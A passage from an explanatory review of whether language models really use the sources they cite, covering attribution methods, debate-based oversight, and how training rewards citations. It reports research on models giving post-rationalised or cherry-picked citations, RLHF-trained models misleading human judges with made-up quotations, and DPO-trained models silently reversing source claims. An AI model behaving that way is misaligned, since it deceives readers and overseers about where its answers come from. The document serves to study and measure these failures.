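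ContextCite can also miss a source because it keeps the earlier part of the answer fixed. If a model writes "He was born in 1990. He is 34 years old.", the age follows from the first sentence. Removing the passage with the birth date therefore has little effect on the second sentence, and ContextCite may find no source for it.

ContextCite is much more reliable when the source text appears only once and the model couldn't have learned it elsewhere. In tests with malicious instructions hidden in a document, it ranked the instruction as the most influential source more than 95% of the time. It is probably less reliable for a well-known date repeated in several Wikipedia passages, which meets neither condition.

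Later methods mostly reduce the computation that removal requires or make it more precise. *AttriBoT* (2024) approximates leave-one-out with less computation, for instance by using a smaller model to discard most of the sources first. *Attributing Response to Context* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) removes one sentence at a time but compares the model's whole range of predictions for each next token, not only the probability of the token it wrote. It measures each difference with Jensen–Shannon divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are, and adds up the results over the answer. On average, this method was about 10.7% more accurate than earlier ones at picking the sentence that human annotators had marked as evidence. But annotators mark sentences that support an answer, and the model may have used a different sentence or none, so this result is only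 indirect evidence about what the model used.

### Comparing predictions with and without the context

Another approach is to remove all the passages at once. This can't show which passage mattered, but it avoids the problem of duplicates and takes only two runs. Vankov, Ivanov and colleagues (2025), in *ConSens*, compare the perplexity of an answer in the two runs. Perplexity measures how surprising a model finds a text, and for a single word it is one divided by the word's probability. If P₀ is the average perplexity without the context and P₁ the average with it, their score simplifies to

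ConSens = (P₀ − P₁) / (P₀ + P₁)

The score ranges from −1 to 1, and a high score means that the context made the answer much more likely. For example, take the answer "David Baker is a biochemist and computational biologist." The calculation excludes words that appear in the question and small words such as "a", which leaves three words. Without any context, their average perplexity is about 3,978. When the context is a sentence about Baker's methods for designing proteins, the perplexity falls to 186 and the score is 0.91. When the context is a sentence stating that David Baker is an English footballer, the answer becomes far less likely and the score is −0.94.

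Researchers usually grade such detectors by AUROC, the chance that a detector ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. ConSens scored 0.92 at distinguishing answers ChatGPT wrote with a Wikipedia article from answers it wrote without one.

That test was fairly easy, because an answer written with access to the article tends to contain details that one written without it lacks. The perplexities also came from a separate, very small Llama model, not from ChatGPT, so they measure how much the article helps another model predict the answer. If ChatGPT had produced a fact from its training and phrased it much as the article did, the answer would probably have scored well.

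### Ten methods on the same claims

Abbas and colleagues tested ten methods on a harder task, predicting whether their substitution test had labelled an answer as coming from memory or from the passages. The table gives each method's average AUROC over the six models.

| What the method measures | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Change in the model's uncertainty at the disputed number, with and without context | 0.79 |
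| Jensen–Shannon divergence at the same token, with and without context | 0.79 |
| ConSens, over the sentence | 0.70 |
| Change in likelihood, over the sentence | 0.67 |
| Sufficiency: whether the cited passage alone keeps the claim likely | 0.67 |
| Leave-one-out, two versions | 0.61 and 0.62 |
| Necessity: whether removing the cited passage makes the claim less likely | 0.59 |
| Entailment: whether a passage supports the claim | 0.51 |
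| TrustMargin, a comparison of likelihood margins | 0.46 |

They also ran the published version of ContextCite on Qwen2.5 7B, where it scored 0.51.

The two best methods examine only the number in question. In a sentence of a dozen tokens, the date may be the only token that indicates where the claim came from, so averaging over the whole sentence weakens the signal. The methods also need the comparison with the no-context run. A model can be as confident in a date it has just read as in one it remembers. With the passages in the input, confidence in the number was no better than guessing at identifying its source for five of the six models.

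The average of 0.79 somewhat overstates performance because it gives every model equal weight. The best methods scored about 0.9 on the smallest model, but only six of that model's answers came from memory. On Llama 3.1 8B, which had 70 such answers, they scored about 0.7. The researchers also told the detector which number to examine. When it had to search all the numbers in an answer from Qwen2.5 7B, about four on average, its AUROC fell from 0.76 to 0.67.

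A more basic problem is that the signal mostly reflects what the model knows. Of the 35 answers that Qwen2.5 7B gave from memory, it could also give 29 without any passages, but the same was true of 191 of the 390 answers in which it followed the passages. Checking only whether the model could answer without passages would therefore give an AUROC of about 0.67. The best detector got 0.78 on this model overall but only 0.65 among answers the model already knew, where a detector is most needed because the model could have used either source.

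### Why the support checkers missed contradictions

Checking for entailment performed about as well as guessing, with an AUROC of 0.51. Abbas and colleagues explain that a model answering from memory picks a passage that agrees with what it has written, so the citation passes the check. They attribute the weakness to this mechanism, not to the classifier.

That explanation doesn't fit their own experiment, in which none of the passages still agreed with an answer from memory. When Qwen2.5 7B took its answer from the passages and gave a citation, the cited passage contained the claimed number 96.5% of the time. A program that only searched the cited passage for that number would therefore have reached an AUROC of about 0.98.

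The entailment classifier scored 0.53 on the same cited passages. On average, it rated the answers from memory as better supported, at 0.33 against 0.21. Three other classifiers did little better. All four classifiers' scores apparently depended more on whether a claim and a passage were about the same thing than on whether the numbers matched. For example, an answer that dates the start of the Seljuk Empire to 1037 may otherwise agree closely with a passage that gives the date as 1866.

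So these particular classifiers failed, but a better checker should detect such contradictions. Language models may be suitable, since the judges in Leung's experiment caught about 86% of the subtlest planted errors. Abbas's team didn't test language models on these claims, though.

The structural blind spot that Abbas's team describe in support checking exists only when the sources are unedited. In that case, as in the Berlin example, even a perfect checker would pass a citation to a passage the model didn't use. This follows from the definition of support, and an experiment with passages edited to contradict the model's memory can't demonstrate it.

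### When a warning is worth showing

A product could use the best detector to warn readers that a claim may not come from its cited source. This helps if the correct warnings are worth more than the false ones cost. Let a false warning cost 1 and a missed claim from memory cost *c*. If the share of warnings that are correct (the precision) is *q*, the average gain per warning is

*qc* − (1 − *q*)

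This is positive only when *q* is greater than 1/(1 + *c*). If both mistakes are equally bad, more than half the warnings have to be correct.

Suppose an assistant makes 1,000 cited claims, of which 80 come from memory, close to the rate for Qwen2.5 7B. A detector with an AUROC of about 0.78 might catch 60% of those 80 and wrongly flag 20% of the other 920. It would give 48 correct warnings and 184 false ones, a precision of 21%.

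| Cost of a missed claim | Precision needed | Net gain from the 232 warnings |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 48 − 184 = −136 |
| 3 | 25% | 144 − 184 = −40 |
| 5 | 17% | 240 − 184 = +56 |

The false warnings outnumber the correct ones because far more claims come from the passages than from memory. If half of the 1,000 claims came from memory, the same detector would give 300 correct warnings and 100 false ones, a precision of 75%. To reach 50% precision at the original rate of claims from memory, it would have to flag only about 5% of the good citations while still catching 60% of the bad ones.

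In the experiment, no model's precision rose above 45%, so warnings never helped when a false warning and a missed claim counted equally. Equal weighting is arguably too strict, since a false warning only makes the reader check a sound citation, while a missed claim leaves a false impression of where it came from. When a missed claim counted three times as much as a false warning, warnings helped for three of the six models, though only one improved much.

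The best result was for Qwen2.5 14B, where warnings on 35% of claims cut the total penalty by 46% when missing a claim from memory was penalized five times as heavily as a false warning. However, one in five of the claims scored for this model came from memory, which is above the 17% at which warning on every claim becomes better than never warning. Warning on every claim would have cut the penalty by 20% without any detector.

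### How a model decides to cite

The methods so far use only a model's predictions. Van Dort and Heuss looked inside Llama 3.1 8B with activation patching, the copying of activations between a run with a relevant document and a run with an irrelevant one. They scored each copy by how far it moved the model's preference for an opening bracket over a full stop:

score = (patched − irrelevant) / (relevant − irrelevant)

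A score of 1 means that the copied activations fully restored the citation, and 0 means that they had no effect.

The model starts matching names between the document and the question in its first layer, which adds information to its representation of "Uganda" in the document. Later layers carry this information to the same word in the question, where it seems to mark the name as one that also appears in the document. Many components in layers 10 to 20 then build on that signal. Disrupting a single attention head, a component that moves information between words, could remove more than 60% of the citing behaviour. But no single head could restore it, and most of those that helped recovered only 10% to 30%. Apparently, several conditions have to hold before the model cites.

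The answer, "Kampala", was not among the strongest influences. The last layers combine the earlier signals at the position of "Kampala", but this is weak evidence that the answer itself mattered, because a model always computes the next token at the position of the previous one.

Van Dort and Heuss could also change how often the model cited. Strengthening the relevant components by 20% restored more than 90% of missing citations and hardly affected whether the answers were correct, so citing and answering seem to be at least partly separate. Weakening the components that citations depended on removed 9 of 13 unwarranted citations. But when the researchers applied the strengthening to their whole set of questions, citations to irrelevant documents also rose slightly, so the adjustment mainly made the model more likely to cite.

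The experiment covered only one small model and single-fact questions, and the researchers limited the patching to questions with the same structure and a clear difference between the two runs. Since the only possible citation was [1], they didn't study how a model chooses between several passages. However, when they tested the strengthened components on 6,808 questions with multiple documents, the share of answers citing exactly the right set rose from 0.1% to 2.4%. They also can't rule out that citing and answering share components.

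### Sources a model names and sources it depends on

*OmniTrace* (Yan, Guo and colleagues, 2026) compares the sources that models cite with the sources their answers depend on, in three open models that can process text, images, audio and video. The method uses the model's attention weights, which determine how much each part of the input contributes as the model computes the next token. It adds up the weights for each passage, image or second of a recording while the model writes, so it needs no extra runs of the model.

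High attention to part of an input doesn't guarantee that it influenced the answer, so the OmniTrace researchers tested the effect of removing the highest-scoring parts. They kept the answer fixed, replaced those parts with blank text, silence or black frames, and measured how much more the answer's probability fell than when they hid the same number of random parts. On Qwen2.5-Omni 7B, the parts OmniTrace picked had 77% to 96% of the effect of those picked by leave-one-out, which needed 16 to 41 extra runs per question.

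They then asked the models to cite their sources. For Qwen2.5-Omni, hiding the traced parts of an audio clip reduced the answer's probability 3.1 times as much as hiding the same number of cited parts. For documents the ratio was 1.7, and for video there was no difference. Of 120 audio answers that gave a time span, 32 repeated the example span from the instructions, so those citations were plainly not records of what the model had used. Asking for citations also changed the answers, and accuracy on video questions fell from 72% to 55%.

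The cited parts of audio clips mattered less than the traced parts for the other two models as well. But for MiniCPM-o 4.5, the cited video seconds and document passages mattered more than the traced ones, perhaps partly because OmniTrace worked badly on that model. With its standard settings, OmniTrace found document passages that had only about a quarter of the effect of those found by removal methods. After Yan and colleagues trained OmniTrace on removal data from MiniCPM-o, the figure rose to 96%.

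Because the check relies on removal, it has the same weakness as leave-one-out. Removing a cited passage may barely change the answer, even if the model used it, because another passage repeats it. The comparison therefore shows that answers often depend less on the sources a model cites than on others in its input, but it doesn't prove that the model didn't use the cited ones. OmniTrace also requires access to attention weights, so people outside the companies that run closed models can't use it to check those models' citations.

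## Why it matters whether the source was used

A reader can check whether a cited passage supports a claim by reading the passage. Checking whether the model used the passage is harder, because someone has to run the model repeatedly, examine its probabilities or look inside the network. This section considers what a reader would gain from the harder test.

### The case for ignoring use

Suppose a tenant asks a model how much notice a landlord must give. If the answer is two months and the cited statute also gives two months, the tenant has what they need, whether the model's answer came from the statute, a forum post in its training data or a guess. People apply this standard to one another. A doctor may recall a dose and then confirm it in a reference book, and the book is as good evidence as it would be if the doctor had read it first.

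The tenant needs only what Worledge and colleagues called corroborative attribution in 2023. Any document that supports the answer can provide it, even one published after the model learned the information.

Requiring models to cite only the sources they used could even leave readers worse off. A model can draw faithfully on a bad web page, and in the comparison by Saxena's team, human judges found that citations added after writing supported the answers more often than citations added during it. A reader who only wants to know whether one claim is true might reasonably prefer a source that supports it better, even if the model didn't use that source to write the claim.

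This argument assumes that the reader opens the source and can judge it. It also treats the citation only as a pointer to evidence, but most readers take it to mean that the answer came from that source.

### What a false history costs

Wallat and colleagues treat a citation that a model writes with its answer as the model's explanation of that answer. In their view, a model that answers from memory should cite itself or leave the citation out. If it cites a document instead, the reader believes the system looked the fact up. They call the result misplaced trust. Even when the claim is true and well supported, the reader may misjudge how far to trust the next one.

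A benefits office might use an assistant that answers questions about an income limit and cites the official guidance. The limit has been the same for years, so the model also learned it in training, and every citation passes a support check. If the government then changes the limit and the office updates the guidance, an assistant that reads the document will give the new figure, while one that answers from memory will give the old figure and cite the new guidance. Support checks done before the change could not have shown which kind of assistant the office had.

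Abbas and colleagues nearly simulated this update in their substitution test. After they changed the documents, Qwen2.5 7B was more than four times as likely to give the original number if it could also produce that number without any passages. Outdated answers would therefore be most common for facts the model can produce without the source. The size of the difference may not carry over to real updates or larger models, since most of the edits moved dates by decades and Qwen2.5 7B is small.

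Whether the assistant used the source it cites matters little to someone with a single question, but it matters a good deal more to an office that has to predict how the assistant will behave when its documents change.

### A passage picked because it agrees

A model that answers from memory and then looks for a matching passage will cite one that agrees with its answer, if any exists. Readers may take that agreement as independent confirmation, and a small calculation shows how much this can mislead them.

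Suppose a reader thinks a claim is 70% likely to be true. A passage on the subject agrees with the claim with probability 0.6 if the claim is true and 0.1 if it is false. Otherwise the passage gives a different answer or none. If software picks one passage without regard to the answer, and that passage agrees, Bayes' rule gives

P(true) = (0.7 × 0.6) / (0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.1) = 0.42 / 0.45 ≈ 0.93

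Now suppose that the model has ten passages and cites any one that agrees. The reader learns only that at least one of the ten does. The chance of that is 1 − 0.4¹⁰ ≈ 0.9999 if the claim is true, but it is still 1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.65 if the claim is false. The result is

P(true) = (0.7 × 0.9999) / (0.7 × 0.9999 + 0.3 × 0.65) ≈ 0.78

A reader who mistakes the second situation for the first will estimate the risk of error at 7% when it is 22%. The citation is weaker evidence that the answer is correct when the model has more passages to choose from.

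| What the reader learns | Probability that the claim is true |
|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 70% |
| One passage, chosen without regard to the answer, agrees | 93% |
| At least one of 3 passages agrees | 89% |
| At least one of 10 agrees | 78% |
| At least one of 50 agrees | 70% |
| Exactly 1 of 10 agrees | 1% |
| Exactly 3 of 10 agree | 63% |
| Exactly 4 of 10 agree | 96% |

The last three rows show what happens when the reader also reads the other nine passages. Each passage that agrees multiplies the odds by 6 (0.6 / 0.1), and each one that doesn't multiplies them by about 0.44 (0.4 / 0.9). If the cited passage is the only one that agrees, the claim is almost certainly false. If four agree, the reader can be more confident than after reading a single passage picked blindly.

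If a reader of the cited passage learns only that it agrees with the claim, the probability that the claim is true stays at 78%. Usually the reader learns more, such as what kind of source it is. A statute's text would hardly ever agree with a false claim about what the statute requires. If the chance of false agreement is 1 in 1,000 instead of 1 in 10, finding one agreeing passage among ten raises the probability to 99.6%. Selecting the tenant's citation because it agrees therefore hardly weakens it as evidence. Abbas et al. describe a passage that agrees with a claim that was not based on it as "evidence lacking confirmatory power", which is too strong, since even the ordinary passages in this example raise the probability from 70% to 78%.

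The calculation assumes that the passages are equally reliable and that, given whether the claim is true, each agrees or disagrees with it independently of the others. Web pages often copy one another, which breaks the second assumption. If all ten passages were copies of one original, they would all agree or all disagree, so searching ten would be no different from searching one. The right figure would then be 93%, but reading the other nine would add nothing. The 70% must already include any weight the reader gives to the fact that the model made the claim.

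This argument is about how the source was selected, which is a separate question from whether the model used it. A model could read ten passages, rely on the one that suits its first guess and ignore the rest. Its citation would be faithful, but the reader would have the same reason for doubt. Conversely, if software always attached the top search result, whatever its content, the model wouldn't have used that passage, but the passage's agreement with the answer would be informative. Post-rationalisation is a particular worry because the model picks the passage for agreeing with its answer.

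When a citation is faithful, the model took the claim from the cited passage, so a reader who treats the answer and the passage as separate evidence is counting the same evidence twice.

### Reasoning that leaves out the cause

Models can also give a misleading account of how they reached an answer in the reasoning they often write before it. Wallat's team based their planting test on a 2023 experiment by Turpin and colleagues, which studied this kind of reasoning. In one version, every worked example in the prompt had (A) as the correct option. The models then favoured (A) on new questions and justified it with plausible arguments that didn't mention the pattern.

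Newer models still leave out such influences. In the test by Zhou and her co-authors, Claude Opus 5.5 rarely credited a user's suggestion that had apparently decided its answer. The test scored a closing statement rather than the reasoning itself, but it is the same kind of omission.

A post-rationalised citation resembles this reasoning in that both look like the history of an answer, and a reader can't detect the problem by judging whether the account is plausible. But Turpin's models left out a cause, whereas a model that cites a passage it didn't use also gives a false one. Hidden reliance on memory is usually less damaging than hidden reliance on an answer's position in a list, because a model's memory is often right, while position has nothing to do with whether an answer is true.

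A citation also points the reader to something outside the model. The reader can open the statute and learn the notice period even if the model never used that text. Written reasoning can sometimes be checked on its own too, as a valid proof can, but if an argument rests on the model's unsupported statements, the reader has no other source to check.

The last difference counts against citations. A model may need to write out its reasoning to solve a hard problem, and the text then helps produce the answer. Wallat and colleagues note that models depend heavily on written reasoning for some tasks and hardly at all for others. In an ordinary cited answer, the marker comes after the claim and can't have helped to produce it. A harder question might therefore make a model rely on its written reasoning without making it cite the sources it actually used.

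### Judges who see only quotations

Some of the best evidence on what a reader can do with selected passages comes from research on scalable oversight, which studies how to supervise AI systems that know more than their supervisors. In a debate, two experts argue for opposite answers in front of a judge. In a consultancy, the judge hears only one expert, and in most experiments the researchers assign that expert the wrong answer half the time. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is in much the same position as the judge in a consultancy.

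In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) gave human experts science-fiction stories of about 28,000 characters that the judges never saw. A debater could write up to 750 characters per turn, including up to 250 of quotation, which the interface certified as word for word and highlighted. Judges chose the right answer in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies, even though debates revealed less of the story, 3.5% on average against 5.8% in consultancies.

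Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, used language models as the experts. A program marked each quotation as verified only if its exact words appeared in the story. Human judges were right 60% of the time with no help, 78% with a consultant and 88% after a debate.

Verification guarantees that the quoted words are in the source. Khan and colleagues explain that without it, an expert arguing for the wrong answer could invent a different story, and the judge could not find out. In their tests with language models as judges, the judges' accuracy fell when the experts could argue but not quote. It was highest when the experts could only quote, because any free text gave the expert with the wrong answer more room to persuade. The sentences around a quotation in an AI answer could have the same effect.

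But a verified quotation can still mislead through what it leaves out, as with the ten passages. Khan's team reviewed all 161 wrong human judgments. In 74% of the wrong consultancies, the judge had failed to get the key evidence out of the consultant, which had a whole story to choose from and often quoted lines that seemed to fit the wrong answer while avoiding those that refuted it. Michael and colleagues found the same problem in 52% of their wrong consultancies. The judges could ask for contrary evidence, but when none appeared, they couldn't tell whether the consultant was hiding it or it didn't exist.

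In a debate, the opponent has read the same story and wants to find whatever the other side left out, so it is also informative if the opponent finds nothing. The remaining errors came largely from experts who had the right answer but quoted the wrong lines, which contributed to 67% of the debates that ended in a wrong answer in Khan's study and 46% in Michael's.

The researchers assigned each expert an answer, and the expert then looked for quotations to support it, so the quotations were post-rationalisation by design. Judges still reached 84% and 88% accuracy. This is good evidence that people can find the truth without faithful citations if another party with access to the full text is looking for the missing passages, but ordinary AI answers come without such an opponent.

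The benefit of debate is smaller or less certain in other settings. When Michael's team used GPT-4 as the expert, judges did about equally well in debates (78%) and consultancies (80%), partly because GPT-4 quoted little. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, found that debate helped a model that couldn't see the source article, but less than reading the article did. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, conclude from such results that some of debate's advantage comes from retrieving evidence rather than from better checking. A reader with access to the source and time to read it should do so.

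Kenton and colleagues also let the consultant choose which side to argue, which is closer to how a chatbot works. The judges, themselves language models, were just as convinced when the consultant chose the wrong side as when it chose the right one.

Selected evidence can also lead people to abandon correct beliefs. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o argue about COVID-19 claims, using and citing reference sources. When a single adviser argued for the wrong answer to a judge who had started out right, the judge was still right afterward in only 49.3% of 140 sessions. Across all sessions, debate raised judges' accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while a single adviser slightly lowered it.

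People seem to benefit from hearing both sides even without a hidden text. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, had Claude Opus 4.5 argue about little-known technologies. Human accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after a debate but didn't improve with a single adviser. When weaker models were the judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, although that drop could be due to chance.

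A developer might therefore add a second model to act as the opponent. Elasky and colleagues tested such a critic on code and logic problems, and it helped in three of five pairings of models. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong answers, and the judge checked the critic's objections instead of summarising them. The critic also needs to see the evidence. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) reports that feedback from a model that hasn't seen the relevant material can be worse than no feedback. For a cited answer, that material should include the passages the first model retrieved but didn't cite.

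### Which tasks need which check

A citation can be enough to check a claim, whether or not the model used the source, if the source settles the claim and somebody reads it. This applies to looking up a statute, a dose or the exact words of a speech. Verbatim quotation makes checking easier because the reader only has to make sure that the quotation isn't out of context, as Worledge and colleagues note (2024).

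When the evidence is mixed, as it often is for the effect of a drug or the details of a breaking story, a reader also needs to know which passages the cited one was chosen from. Proof that the model used the cited passage would be little help with this, but a list of the retrieved passages that disagree with it would be far more useful, as would an opposing person or program assigned to find them.

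Whether a model used the source matters most to people responsible for a whole system rather than a single answer. The benefits office needs to know that the assistant will follow the guidance when it changes. A hospital that allows answers only from approved documents can't enforce that rule by checking whether the documents support the answers, because a model that used none of them could still pass. A developer fixing a wrong answer needs to know where it came from, since misreading a passage and recalling something false require different fixes.

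The hardest case is a reader who can't judge whether the source supports the answer, such as a patient faced with a clinical guideline. Knowing that the model relied on the guideline only partly substitutes for understanding it, because the model may have misread it. But in the news test by Suzgun's team, very few of the wrong answers came from misreading the right source. If clinical questions are at all similar, proof that the answer came from the guideline would be valuable to the patient, and a citation alone doesn't provide that proof.

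## What training rewards in a citation

Proof that an answer came from its cited source would be valuable, so developers might try to train models to cite only what they used. In the later stages of training, developers score a model's answers and adjust its weights so that high-scoring answers become more likely. The model will learn to cite the sources it used only if its score depends on doing so, which hasn't been the case in most training so far.

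### References for the raters

Two early systems gave references largely to help the people scoring their answers. In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) trained OpenAI's GPT-3 to use a text-only web browser. The model could search, follow links and copy useful extracts, which the software saved as references. The model then wrote its answer from the question and these extracts.

Human labellers compared pairs of answers to the same question. Because the answers came with references, labellers mainly had to judge whether the extracts supported them, rather than research every claim themselves, which would have been slow and left a lot to individual judgment. The researchers used these comparisons to train a reward model, a second network that predicts which answer people will prefer. The best version of WebGPT wrote 64 answers to each question and kept the one the reward model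 scored highest. Labellers preferred its answers to answers written by people using the same browser 56% of the time.

*Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (Menick, Trebacz and colleagues, 2022) describes GopherCite, a DeepMind model that gave a single quotation with each answer. Software forced the quotation to match the web page word for word. Raters marked whether the answer was a plausible reply and whether the quotation supported it. Their instructions required the evidence to be "sufficient to convince you that the whole answer is true". On a set of factual questions, 50% of the model's first attempts passed both tests. When a reward model picked the best of 64 attempts at each question, 80% of its picks passed.

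Both teams warned that evidence chosen to convince a rater could mislead. Nakano's team wrote that their procedure encouraged models to "cherry-pick references that they expect labelers to find convincing", even when those references didn't fairly represent the evidence. They saw early signs of this in WebGPT, which usually accepted the assumptions built into a question. When asked whether dreaming of something and making a wish brings success, it answered that the power of thought can make a wish come true.

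GopherCite's reward model couldn't detect misleadingly selective quotations. Menick's team gave it only what the human raters saw, which included the quotation but not the rest of the page. A quotation that misrepresented its page could therefore score as well as a fair one.

Menick and his co-authors also showed that a supported answer can be false. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, raters found 59.3% of GopherCite's answers plausible and supported, but only 22.2% truthful and informative. Asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, the model answered "wings" and quoted a page about the company's slogan. The format encouraged such answers because hardly any web page states that Red Bull doesn't make people grow wings, so the model had little to quote in support of the true answer.

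Neither system rewarded the model for using its evidence. Menick and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't try to guarantee that the quotation explains why the model made the claim. GopherCite wrote the claim first and then chose a quotation for it. WebGPT collected its extracts before answering, which gave them a better chance of influencing the answer, but a model that already favoured one answer could have searched for extracts that agreed with it.

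### What people's preferences pay for

A reward model gives each answer a score *r*, and training fits the scores to people's choices with the equation

P(people prefer A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Developers then train the answering model to raise *r*, usually with a penalty for changing too much from its starting point. If raters check citations and mark down the bad ones, a bad citation lowers *r*. If they don't check, a bad citation doesn't lower *r*, and if they take any citation as a sign of quality, it raises *r*.

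Votes from the general public suggest that bad citations can help an answer win. For *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) ran a website where people put questions to two anonymous models with web search and voted for the better answer. They fitted a version of the same equation to about 12,000 votes, adding terms for features of the answers. A positive coefficient means that answers with more of that feature tended to win.

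The number of citations had a coefficient of 0.21. For about 800 conversations, a language model also compared each claim with its cited page. Supporting citations had a coefficient of 0.29 and irrelevant ones 0.27. If two answers are otherwise equal, a lead of one standard deviation in either kind raises an answer's chance of winning from 50% to about 57%. Citations that contradicted the claim had no significant effect.

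Some of the irrelevant citations would have been hard to spot because they led to pages on a related subject or to pages whose content the claim only slightly overstated. The result is also a correlation, and answers with many citations may have been better in ways the researchers didn't measure. But a reward model trained on these votes would learn the correlation whatever its cause.

Experts voted differently from the voters in Search Arena. In *SciArena* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), 102 researchers compared answers to scientific questions, with both models working from the same retrieved papers. All had published at least two peer-reviewed papers and had an hour's training in the task. They tended to prefer answers with supporting citations (coefficient 0.155) and to vote against answers with irrelevant or contradicting ones (−0.154). The number of citations hardly mattered (0.039).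 Expertise probably explains part of the difference between the two studies, but their questions and instructions also differed.

Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, reanalysed 12,249 of the SciArena votes. They separated the number of citations from their diversity, which is higher when an answer draws more evenly on many sources. An increase of one standard deviation in diversity raised an answer's chance of winning by 1.8 percentage points, while the same increase in citation count lowered it by 3.5 points. The original analysis had found a slightly positive effect of citation count in the same data, so whether the effect is positive or negative depends on what else the analysis takes into account.

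Hou's team found the same two tendencies in a smaller set of 169 comparisons by researchers, who also marked down answers whose numbered citations didn't match the reference list. A one-standard-deviation increase in mismatches lowered an answer's chance of winning by 10.1 points.

Developers often replace human raters with language models because the models are cheaper. Hou's team had four open models judge the same pairs of answers without access to the cited sources. On the SciArena pairs, all four favoured diverse citations more strongly than people did, but in the smaller set, none penalised mismatched citations as people had.

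The researchers then altered the reference lists but not the answers. Shuffling the words in titles or changing the years made the judges 6 to 20 percentage points less likely to choose an answer. Swapping the links between references, so that each led to a different paper, lowered that likelihood by only 2 to 4 points. A model trained with such a judge would be rewarded more for tidy-looking references than for links that lead to the right paper.

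### Learning to defend wrong answers

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on people's ratings, can also make the model more persuasive when it is wrong. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. The model had to choose between two possible answers to a question about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens and argue for its choice.

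They began with a small Llama 2 model that had learned to imitate answers and arguments from the debate experiments by Michael's team, then trained it with one of two reward models. The first predicted people's judgments of such arguments, collected for Khan's debate study, and the second predicted votes on Chatbot Arena, a public site for comparing chatbots. Neither reward model was designed to reward deception.

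The researchers hired 35 people experienced in this kind of reading to judge answers to 250 questions. The readers could see the passage but had only three minutes per question, and they earned twice as much for a correct judgment as for a wrong one.

| | Reward from judgments of arguments | Reward from Chatbot Arena votes |
|---|---|---|
| Change in the share of answers that readers approved | +6.0 points | +9.4 points |
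| Readers' error rate, before and after RLHF | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Share of wrong answers that readers approved, before and after | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% |

The model itself barely became more accurate. In a separate test, programming students approved 29.6% of a model's wrong programs before it was trained to pass two simple checks, and 47.9% afterward.

The wrong answers were convincing partly because of the evidence the model gave for them. The model invented evidence before RLHF too, but that evidence was sometimes nonsensical or irrelevant, and after RLHF it was more believable. In one case it defended a wrong answer about open-access journals with made-up quotations full of economic statistics, and a reader wrote that the statistics showed the answer was correct. The model also picked out real fragments of the passage that seemed to support a wrong answer, which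 made the deception hard to catch even for readers who checked the text.

Wen and colleagues also trained models with actual correctness as the reward. Those models became more accurate, and their wrong answers misled people far less often. This is good evidence that the reward, rather than reinforcement learning in general, caused the problem.

The time limit probably made the effect larger. A 5,000-token passage takes perhaps 15 minutes to read, so the readers could only search it for relevant parts, though many people do the same when they open a long cited page. The model was also small, and learning from debaters may have made it more inclined to argue a case than an ordinary assistant. Software like GopherCite's would have blocked the invented quotations, but not the real quotations chosen to mislead.

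Zahraei and colleagues found a related effect of direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers without a separate reward model. They followed the open model Tulu 3 70B through its training and had it summarise documents that made sensitive claims it disagreed with. After DPO, the share of faithful summaries fell from 90.9% to 36.3%, and the share that reversed the claim without saying so rose from 6.2% to 46.9%.

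Zahraei's team suggest that the training pairs marked faithful summaries of objectionable documents as the worse answers. The test didn't involve citations, but a link beside a summary that reversed its source's meaning would lead to a page that states the opposite.

### Rewarding only the correct answer

Reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR) rewards a model for answers that software can check, so it doesn't need human raters. Developers have used it to train search agents such as Search-R1, ReSearch and R-Search, all based on the open model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The agents get a reward when their final answer matches a reference answer, and R-Search also gets one for steps in its search. A correct answer gets the same reward whether its citation is right or wrong.

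Khan and Bhuyan ran their planting test on all three agents and the model they came from. They turned off the agents' search and gave every model the same five passages, so a difference in citations couldn't come from one agent finding better sources. The table shows the share of cited sentences whose citation moved to an uncited passage after the researchers added four words to that passage.

| Question collection | Original model | Search-R1 | ReSearch | R-Search |
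|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 14.0% | 12.8% | 14.1% | 14.7% |
| QAMPARI | 9.1% | 13.4% | 7.5% | 12.2% |
| HAGRID | 14.8% | 13.8% | 13.6% | 18.6% |
| RAGTruth | 2.9% | 4.1% | 3.6% | 5.9% |

No agent was significantly better than the original model on any collection, and only R-Search was significantly worse, by 3.0 percentage points on RAGTruth (95% confidence interval 1.2 to 4.8). That difference was no longer significant when the researchers planted the words in a passage from another question, or counted a citation anywhere in the answer.

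Khan and Bhuyan conclude that rewarding correct answers "buys nothing in citation faithfulness", but their data don't quite establish this. The experiment had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about seven points. On Natural Questions, an improvement that large would halve the original model's rate of unfaithful citations. On RAGTruth it would be impossible, because the original rate was only 2.9%. The confidence interval for Search-R1 on Natural Questions runs from 6.9 points better to 4.2 points worse. The results make a dramatic improvement unlikely, but RLVR could still have reduced the rate by a third on some collections.

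The agents also had to work in an unfamiliar format. Search-R1 replied "I don't know" to 42% of the Natural Questions items, compared with 30% for the original model, perhaps because it would normally have searched again. The two models were therefore scored on somewhat different questions. Agents that choose their own sources might cite them differently. The researchers had no model trained on the same data without reinforcement learning, so they couldn't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning.

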